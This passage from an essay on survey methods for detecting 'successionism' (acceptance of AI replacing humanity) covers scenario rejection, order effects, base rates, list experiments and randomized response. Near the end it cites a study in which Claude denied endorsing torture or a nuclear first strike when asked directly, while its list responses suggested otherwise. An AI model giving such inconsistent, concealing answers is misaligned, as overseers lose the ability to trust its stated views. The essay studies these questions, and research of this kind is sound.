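The researchers measured this in a survey of about 1,500 American adults. Each person made five choices between two programs and "neither program". Each program was a regular finger-prick test, at a monthly cost, that would reduce the risk of a particular illness starting at a stated age. After each choice, the researchers asked people when they thought they would "begin to value highly" the benefits of each program.

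Respondents said they would never benefit from 8% of the programs. For the other 13,884, the researchers compared the time respondents gave with the time in the scenario.

| When respondents expected to benefit | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| Around the stated time | 30% |
| Sooner | 59% |
| Later | 11% |

These figures probably overstate how often people changed the scenario, because someone could fully accept that they would get diabetes at 77 and still value protection from it today. Cameron and colleagues treat the question as equivalent to asking when the benefits would start, but admit the question may not have been ideal.

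To correct for the adjustments, they first estimated how much weight people gave to money, years of illness and years of lost life. They let each weight depend on how far a person had departed from the scenario:

weight = weight if the person accepts the scenario + a × (1 if "never", otherwise 0) + b × (years between the expected and stated times)

The researchers estimated *a* and *b* from people's choices, then set both adjustments to zero to predict what people would have chosen if they had accepted the stated times.

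For a 45-year-old earning $42,000 a year, the correction raised the estimated value of reducing the immediate risk of sudden death by one in a million from $4.57 to $6.10. It lowered the value of the same reduction in a risk 20 years away from $2.43 to zero. A government that used the uncorrected numbers might reject a program that people want now and pay for one that they don't. But the correction may be wrong. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that the same people supplied both the choices and the adjustments, so something else about them could have influenced both.

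Economists usually detect protest answers by asking people why they said no. In this survey, "I can't afford it" counted as a legitimate reason for choosing neither program, while "I did not believe the programs would work" was a sign of scenario rejection. A survey on displacement needs a similar follow-up, because someone who rates all six of the earlier scenarios at 100 may be strongly attached to humanity, or may be protesting against AI companies and ignoring the differences between the scenarios.

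Whether to correct the answers depends on what they are for. Cameron and colleagues point out that shoppers may adjust sellers' claims similarly, so a researcher who wants to predict real purchases might leave the adjustments in. A pollster who wants to predict votes on an AI law should probably leave people's doubts in, because those doubts will also affect how they vote. But to learn how good or bad people think a particular future would be, the pollster has to separate that judgment from their doubts.

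### When moral judgments shape beliefs about facts

Some of Royzman's students may have expected incest to do harm because they thought it was wrong. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) investigated whether moral judgments can affect factual beliefs in this way.

In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto asked over 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and condom education in high schools. Participants first judged how moral each practice was regardless of its consequences, then estimated its costs and benefits. On all four issues, people who thought a practice more immoral also expected it to have more costs and fewer benefits. The link was stronger among people with firm moral convictions and people who thought they knew a lot about the issue.

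By itself, this could mean that people ignored the instruction to set consequences aside and condemned whatever they expected to do harm. So Liu and Ditto ran an experiment in which participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment was inherently moral or inherently immoral, with no mention of its costs or benefits. The essays changed participants' factual beliefs as well as their moral views. Those who read that capital punishment was immoral became more likely to think that it kills innocent people and less likely to think that it prevents crime. Some readers may have reasonably guessed that a policy with good moral arguments against it would also have other faults, but the essays gave no evidence of any.

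People also change scenarios that specify the facts. In the footbridge dilemma, you can save several people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man into its path. Liu and Ditto found that people who thought pushing him was inherently wrong also thought he was less likely to stop the trolley. In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song found that the perceived probability of success differed between a dilemma like this one and one like the switch version, where you pull a switch to divert the trolley.

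If this holds for AI, the people most opposed to replacement may be the least willing to accept the stipulation that the AIs are conscious and have good lives.

Their forecasts of displacement might change too, but this inference is weaker because Liu and Ditto studied beliefs about what an act would lead to, not whether it would happen. The direction of any change is also unclear, because someone who dreads displacement might exaggerate its probability or might seek comfort in thinking it will never come. A split design keeps the two answers separate but doesn't make them independent. The German ratings showed almost no link between the two on average across 71 statements, but this doesn't rule out a link within individuals.

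### Testing whether one answer affects the other

A researcher can put the two items in random order, so that half the respondents give their forecast first and half give their badness rating first. Here are some invented results:

| | Average when answered first | Average when answered second |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of displacement | 30% | 24% |
| Badness if it happens | 70 | 71 |

In this example, people who rated the badness of displacement first gave forecasts six points lower, so thinking about badness seems to have made displacement look less likely. Giving a forecast first hardly affected the badness ratings. If 1,000 people answered in each order and the answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 2.6 points only about one time in 20.

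If rating the badness raised some people's forecasts and lowered others', the average might stay at 30% despite the influence. The researcher should therefore also check whether the correlation between the two answers depends on their order.

Another option is to ask one group only for a forecast and another group only for a badness rating. Then neither answer can affect the other, but because nobody answers both questions, the researcher can't identify people who think displacement is likely and not bad, which was the purpose of separating the two questions. The researcher can only use the two groups' percentages to set upper and lower limits on how many such people there are.

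Asking everyone both questions in random order seems better for most purposes than giving each question to a separate group. If each question is on its own page and people can't go back, they answer the first without having seen the second. Those first answers are as free of influence from the other question as answers from separate groups, and the researcher still gets both answers from everyone. Separate groups would help mainly if people could tell from the survey's introduction that both questions were coming.

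But neither method can undo an influence that began before the survey. If someone has long hated the idea of AI successors, that hatred may have already shaped their forecast, and they will give the same forecast whichever question comes first. A researcher could look for this by copying Liu and Ditto's experiment. Some participants would read an essay on whether human control is worth keeping for its own sake, with nothing about what AI can do, and then everyone would forecast displacement. If the essay changed the forecasts, that would show that valuations can influence them.

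An essay on AI progress with no moral arguments would test the opposite influence, that of forecasts on judgments of badness. If *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is right that people who build AI drift towards beliefs that make them comfortable with their work, evidence that displacement is likely might lower their badness ratings, even though that evidence has no bearing on whether displacement is bad.

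### Checks for a survey on AI displacement

A survey should first test whether people understood the description. Cameron's respondents went through 24 screens of preparation, including comprehension questions, before they made any choices. A survey on displacement could ask whether the AIs killed anyone, whether they are conscious and whether humans could have stayed in charge. Anyone who got an answer wrong would reread the description. These questions would catch careless reading but not disbelief, because people can understand a description without believing it.

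After the rating, the survey should therefore have one question about belief for each stipulation. For example, it could ask, "When you gave your rating, were you picturing AIs that have feelings?" Those who say no can then describe what they pictured. The survey shouldn't ask, "Do you think AIs will ever be conscious?" because that asks for a forecast, and someone who says no may have had no trouble supposing that they were. Cameron and colleagues mention a similar question in a 1994 pollution survey, where people who didn't believe the stated time for nature to recover could say whether they thought it would take more or less time. Bostyn (2018) notes in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* that some researchers who use trolley dilemmas also measure how well people suspended their disbelief.

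Asking people whether they believe the scenario before they rate it could create doubts, but people asked afterwards might invent doubts to justify a harsh rating. The researcher could ask some people immediately after the rating and others a few weeks later, as Royzman did. If far fewer people reported doubts after the delay, some of the doubts reported immediately were probably excuses.

Finally, the researcher should analyze the ratings both with and without the people who rejected a stipulation. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 respondents accepted everything in a description of happy AI successors and 400 didn't. If 20% of the accepters and 5% of the rejecters said that replacement was not bad, the share would be 14% among all respondents and 20% among accepters. We don't know what the 400 would have said if they had accepted the description, so the share if everyone had done so could be anywhere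 within these limits:

lowest: 120 ÷ 1,000 = 12%

highest: (120 + 400) ÷ 1,000 = 52%

The 20% may be too high, because people who hate the idea of replacement may be the most likely to reject the stipulations, in which case dropping them removes many of the objectors. But some people who reject the stipulations could be like Dev, who would stop objecting if he believed that the AIs were conscious, so the 14% may be too low. The researcher should report both numbers, along with how many people rejected each stipulation. If 35% didn't believe that the AIs were conscious and only 5% doubted that humans had consented, the researcher would know to rewrite the part about consciousness.

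A correction like Cameron's could narrow the range. The researcher would ask people how likely they thought it was, when they gave their rating, that the AIs were conscious and living well. Carla said 80% and rated replacement at 26, while Dev said 20% and rated it at 74. A straight line through those two points gives a rating of 10 at 100%, which is what both would say if they accepted the stipulation. This works because Carla and Dev have the same values. If Dev had been as attached to humanity as Edith, his true answer would have been 74, and the correction would have wrongly lowered it to 10.

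These checks require a large sample. In Royzman's last study, only 32% of students could believe that the siblings' behavior would have no bad consequences. If people found peaceful replacement by happy AIs equally hard to believe, a researcher would need to survey about 1,600 people to get 500 who accepted it.

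## What an answer reveals about the person who gives it

A respondent may accept every stipulation, picture conscious AIs living good lives after the last humans have died peacefully, and say that this would be fine, without being a successionist. Conditional questions, like blood tests, sometimes give false positives, and when few people hold a view, the false positives can outnumber the real cases.

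### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is someone who gives a successionist answer without being a successionist, and a false negative is a successionist who gives the usual answer. Both depend on how successionism is defined. A broad definition arguably includes anyone who would accept AI replacing humanity under ideal conditions a million years from now. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a narrower definition that covers people who foresee AI leading to human extinction during our lifetimes and accept it. Voters and employers probably care more about whether someone is a successionist in Critch's sense.

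By that standard, the voter in the forum debate who didn't much care whether humans died out in 500 years or 600 would be a false positive, because that voter didn't want humans to die out anytime soon. So would a philosophy student who agrees in a seminar that happier beings would make the universe better, but then protests against AI companies. The student was answering the question in the abstract, as the teacher intended.

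The questioner could add, "Would you accept this if it began in ten years, with today's AI companies in charge?" The student would say no, but so might a successionist who thinks those companies would botch it, because the answer now depends on forecasts again.

Many false negatives probably come from fear of what others will think. Successionists know their view is taboo, and Vox's reporter got into Faggella's symposium only by agreeing to name nobody except the keynote speakers. A question's wording can also cause false negatives. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose the torment and destruction of humans but remain open to digital species replacing us. A question about a massacre would not identify them, because they would truthfully condemn it.

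Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort an answer only when four conditions are all met. They must have in mind someone who might judge them (possibly themselves), think this person could learn or guess their answer, believe they know which answer the person prefers, and expect to be worse off if they give a different one. An employee of an AI company who fills in a survey at work could easily meet all four.

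Social pressure can also favor successionism. When a former congressman told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Someone there who privately doubted successionism might have kept quiet or pretended to agree.

### Why most positive results could be wrong

Suppose 5% of 1,000 people are successionists, and the question correctly identifies 70% of them and correctly rules out 90% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how accurate any such question is.

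| | Successionists | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a successionist answer | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Give the usual answer | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

chance that someone who gives a successionist answer is a successionist = 35 ÷ 130 = 27%

The question classifies 89% of the group correctly, but nearly three quarters of the people who seem to be successionists aren't. This is because non-successionists outnumber successionists by 19 to 1. They also far outnumber successionists among the people who pause before answering.

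Detecting every successionist would only raise the 27% to 34%, while clearing 99% of non-successionists instead of 90% would raise it to 79%. A questioner who wants to identify individuals should therefore focus mainly on avoiding false positives, by following up every "that would be fine" with questions about timing, consent and the alternative.

The usual answer is more reliable, since only 15 of the 870 people who give it (1.7%) are successionists. But few people in the whole group were successionists to begin with, and the question still misses 30% of them.

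A pollster who only wants to know how common successionism is can correct for the errors without identifying anyone:

true share = (share of successionist answers − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here that gives (13% − 10%) ÷ (70% − 10%) = 5%, which is right. But if the pollster wrongly assumed a false positive rate of 12%, the same survey would give 1.7%, and if they assumed 8%, it would give 8.1%. Nobody knows the rate to within two points, so a corrected figure of 5% shouldn't inspire much confidence.

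### How common successionism might be

The 27% also depends on the share of successionists among the people asked. If half the people at Faggella's symposium were successionists, 88% of those who gave a successionist answer to the same question would be successionists.

Critch seems to be the only person who has published an estimate for people who build AI. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. If the true share is 1%, only 7% of the developers who gave a successionist answer would be successionists, compared with 44% if it is 10%.

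Critch didn't choose these colleagues at random or publish a count. Successionists may enjoy arguing with him, or they may avoid someone who campaigns against their view, so it's hard to guess whether his estimate is too high or too low. People also sometimes react to the news by saying "humanity doesn't deserve to survive" without meaning it, so he may have counted some who don't hold the view. He gives the same range, 1 to 10%, for the share of all humans he expects to come to tolerate an economy that leaves people out, but that is a forecast, not an estimate of current opinion.

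Other writers describe without numbers how common it is to accept or welcome AI replacing humanity. A commenter on the forum post *Given extinction worries, why don't AI researchers* says that a "significant minority" of AI researchers think human extinction in favor of flourishing AIs would be a benefit, but doesn't explain how they know. The Wall Street Journal essay that Slashdot excerpts says that being untroubled by AI pushing humanity aside is "a niche position in the AI world", but one with influential believers. Vox says successionism is not a fringe view and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, though attending doesn't imply agreement, as the former congressman showed.

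These descriptions could all fit 3% or 10%. Teslo's estimate for the AI safety community doesn't help, because it counts supporters of handover, who may want humans to survive. The large survey by Grace and colleagues doesn't help either, because they asked AI researchers how likely extinction was without asking separately whether it would be bad.

### List experiments

Some successionists state their view openly. Hans Moravec described himself in 1989 as an author who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century", according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. A direct question would be enough to identify him as a successionist. Survey researchers have developed indirect methods for people who won't admit to a view, and political scientists use the list experiment most.

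The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group of AI researchers might see these statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones:

- AI companies should publish all their safety tests.
- Universities should train their own large models.
- Most research papers are too long.
- Programming will be a common job in 2050.

The other group sees the same list plus a fifth statement, "It would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity." If the first group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the second with 2.15, the difference of 0.05 means that about 5% agree with the fifth statement. Nobody can tell who they are, except for anyone who agrees with all five. Good lists mix popular and unpopular statements so that few people agree with everything or nothing.

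This privacy costs a lot of precision. Suppose that 2,000 people take part, with 1,000 in each group, and that the number of statements people agree with has a variance of about 1:

standard error = √(1 ÷ 1,000 + 1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

If the true share is 5%, 95% of such surveys would give an estimate between about −4% and 14%, so the researcher couldn't tell a 5% minority from none. An 80% chance of detecting a minority of that size would require roughly 12,500 respondents, more AI researchers than most surveys could reach.

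One of the improvements Blair and colleagues describe is the double list experiment. Everyone sees two different lists, and the sensitive statement appears in one list for half the respondents and in the other list for the rest. This roughly halves the variance, so the standard error falls to 3.2 points, which is still too large.

The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't affect their answers to the others. If the statement about replacing humanity annoyed one respondent in 20 enough to lower their count by one, the estimate of 5% would fall to zero. Some people may also hold successionist views they haven't admitted to themselves, and the method can't reveal those because a list hides answers only from other people.

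A direct question may be better even though some people will lie. According to the *Errata* to Blair and colleagues' paper, a list experiment with 2,000 respondents is more accurate than a direct question only if lying would shift the direct result by more than 3.9 percentage points. If 5% of people are successionists and half of them deny it, the direct result is only 2.5 points too low.

### Warner's randomized response

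The coin toss described earlier, in which heads forces a "yes", is a variant of a method that Warner published in 1965. In Warner's original version, nobody has to give a false answer. Each respondent privately spins a spinner that selects one of two opposite statements, and then says whether the selected statement is true of them:

- With probability p: "I would accept AI replacing humanity."
- With probability 1 − p: "I would not accept AI replacing humanity."

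The researcher hears "true" or "false" but doesn't know which statement the person was answering. If s is the share of people who would accept replacement, then:

share who say "true" = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

Solving this for s gives Warner's estimator:

estimate of s = (share who say "true" − (1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1)

With n respondents, its variance is:

variance = s(1 − s) ÷ n + p(1 − p) ÷ (n × (2p − 1)²)

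Suppose the spinner selects "I would accept" 70% of the time and 32% of 2,000 respondents say "true". The estimate is (0.32 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40, or 5%. The variance is about 0.00002 + 0.00066 = 0.00068, and its square root gives a standard error of 2.6 points. Nearly all of the variance comes from the second term, which is the noise the spinner adds.

| Method, with 2,000 respondents and a true share of 5% | Standard error | Where 95% of estimates would fall |
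|---|---|---|
| Direct question, if everyone is honest | 0.5 points | 4% to 6% |
| Warner's method with a 70% spinner | 2.6 points | 0% to 10% |
| Double list experiment | 3.2 points | −1% to 11% |
| Single list experiment | 4.5 points | −4% to 14% |

Warner's method does better than either list experiment here but would still fail to distinguish 5% from zero about half the time. A 90% spinner would reduce the standard error to about 1 point but give respondents less privacy. With the 70% spinner, someone who says "true" has an 11% chance of being a successionist, up from 5% before they answered. With the 90% spinner, the chance is 32%, which might be enough to make a nervous employee lie.

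### Whether people answer indirect questions more truthfully

Researchers can check these methods when they know the right answer. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion and compared the results with official records. Direct questions missed the true vote share by 24.9 percentage points and list experiments by 18.0. Randomized response, with a practice question to help people understand it, missed by 1.5.

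Höglinger and Jann (2018) argue in *More is not always better* that a correct total can hide individual mistakes, because the errors cancel out if as many people falsely say yes as falsely say no. They paid 6,505 people to complete an online survey in which everyone could win an extra $2, either by predicting a die roll or by rolling a six. People reported their own results, so they could cheat, and the researchers later asked whether they had reported honestly. In the game of rolling a six, the researchers had recorded every roll, so they knew who was lying.

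Two common kinds of randomized response, including one with forced answers, did no better than asking directly. In a newer variant called the crosswise model, people answer a sensitive question and a harmless one in their heads, then say only whether the two answers are the same. This variant led more cheaters to confess, but it also increased false confessions by honest players.

False positives would be a serious problem when searching for a small minority. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model* describes an earlier experiment by Höglinger and Diekmann, in which the crosswise model estimated that 8% of respondents had received a donated organ and 5% had had Chagas disease, a rare tropical infection. The true figures were close to zero. A survey with the same error could report that 5% of AI researchers are successionists when none are.

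*Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 experiments on getting people to answer sensitive questions truthfully. Of the 20 papers that used list experiments, 13 found a significant improvement. But the review counted a change in people's answers as an improvement, without checking whether the new answers were true. *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* looked at 39 studies that began by assuming a higher estimate is more honest, and in 17 of them the researchers came to doubt that assumption.

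How much people lie also varies by subject. In the list experiments that Blair and colleagues collected where researchers expected underreporting, direct questions gave estimates that were 3.5 percentage points too low on average, according to the *Errata*. An error of that size hardly matters for a view that half the population holds, but it would hide most of a 5% minority.

*Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) used list experiments partly because people trust randomized response less and it is harder to run online. AI researchers should find the arithmetic easy, but they may be quick to suspect that a virtual coin flip isn't private.

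Nobody seems to have used either method to ask people about AI replacing humanity. The nearest attempt is Chupilkin's *Hidden Topics* (2026), which gave lists of statements to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. Some lists included a statement that torture, discrimination, mass surveillance or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. Claude rejected all four statements when asked directly, but the number of statements it reported agreeing with rose when any one of them was on the list. Adding "The Sun rises in the West" had no such effect on any model. Chupilkin cautions that language models don't have beliefs in the human sense, and none of the statements concerned AI successors.

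### Whether people act on their answers

Even if a researcher finds out that a person would accept replacement, the person's conduct may still be surprising. Someone who rates the badness of a peaceful replacement at 5 might campaign to slow AI because they expect a violent one, or because they don't want to die. Someone who rates it at 100 might work for an AI company because they think the alternative is a worse company.

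Blue Rose asked the same Americans about an AI-run future and about a button that would stop AI from advancing, but Teslo's summary gives the two percentages separately. The individual answers would show whether people who don't mind such a future are less willing to push the button. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers whether faster or slower progress would be better, so their data might show whether researchers whose answers overlap heavily between extinction and good outcomes are more likely to want faster progress. Even a strong link wouldn't prove that the values came first, since people may adopt successionism after committing to building AI quickly.

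*Sensitive Questions* (Imai, 2015) lists statistical methods that use people's answers to indirect questions about hidden attitudes to predict other things about them, such as their behavior. But this is almost hopeless when the view is rare. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 respondents can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it is more than 20 percentage points. If 9% of the people who oppose slowing AI were successionists, compared with 1% of the people who support it, the experiment would probably fail to detect the 8-point gap, even though successionists would be nine times as common among the opponents.

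Critch worries that successionists could steer economic activity covertly as well as openly, and that those in AI development could work together without ever saying which kind of successionist they are. This is plausible but hard to refute, because a lack of visible cooperation also fits the theory.

### Motives and arguments

One could object that exposing people's motives distracts from whether they are right. Anyone can examine the premises of Shiller's argument for artificial replacement, and those premises would be no less true if someone who hated humanity had written them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the view's appeal by what it offers people who build AI, who get to see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. Even if that explanation is accurate, AI successors could still be worth having. Opponents of successionism have motives too, since most of them want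 to stay alive and some are paid to warn about AI.

Looking for motives can also end an argument too early. If Fiona had called Gabe a secret successionist in the first minute, she would have had no reason to check whether his 3% was correct. Gabe couldn't easily have disproved the accusation, because a real secret successionist would deny it too. In the base-rate example, someone who made such accusations from one answer would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

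The objection is convincing when listeners can check an argument for themselves, but much weaker when someone asks to be trusted with the decision. Suppose the head of safety at an AI company is the only person who has seen a new model's test results, and has to decide whether to release it. If holding it back would do 10 points of harm, someone who shares Ana's values would release it only if the probability of displacement was below 10%, while someone who shares Ben's would release it even if displacement were certain. Both could read the test results honestly and agree on every number in them. The public would see only the decision, which would depend on how bad the head of safety thought displacement would be, a question nobody had asked.

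The best reason to ask these questions is that the answers show what a person values. The commenter on *Given extinction worries, why don't AI researchers* thinks the public "urgently needs to understand" that some researchers welcome extinction, because those researchers' values are so different. Critch adds that people would still need to know this if the technical problem of making AI obedient were solved, since an AI could obey a creator who doesn't care whether humanity survives.

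The reasons for asking apply to people who want authority over the outcome, a much smaller group than everyone with an opinion about AI. Asking all of them the same conditional question, in public and before they are appointed, would be fairer than searching for successionists among people who sound too calm. An unusual answer should lead to more questions, because it would often be a false positive. A dishonest answer would at least be on the record. The company could also publish the test results, so that outsiders could apply their own ratings and have less need to know anyone's motives.
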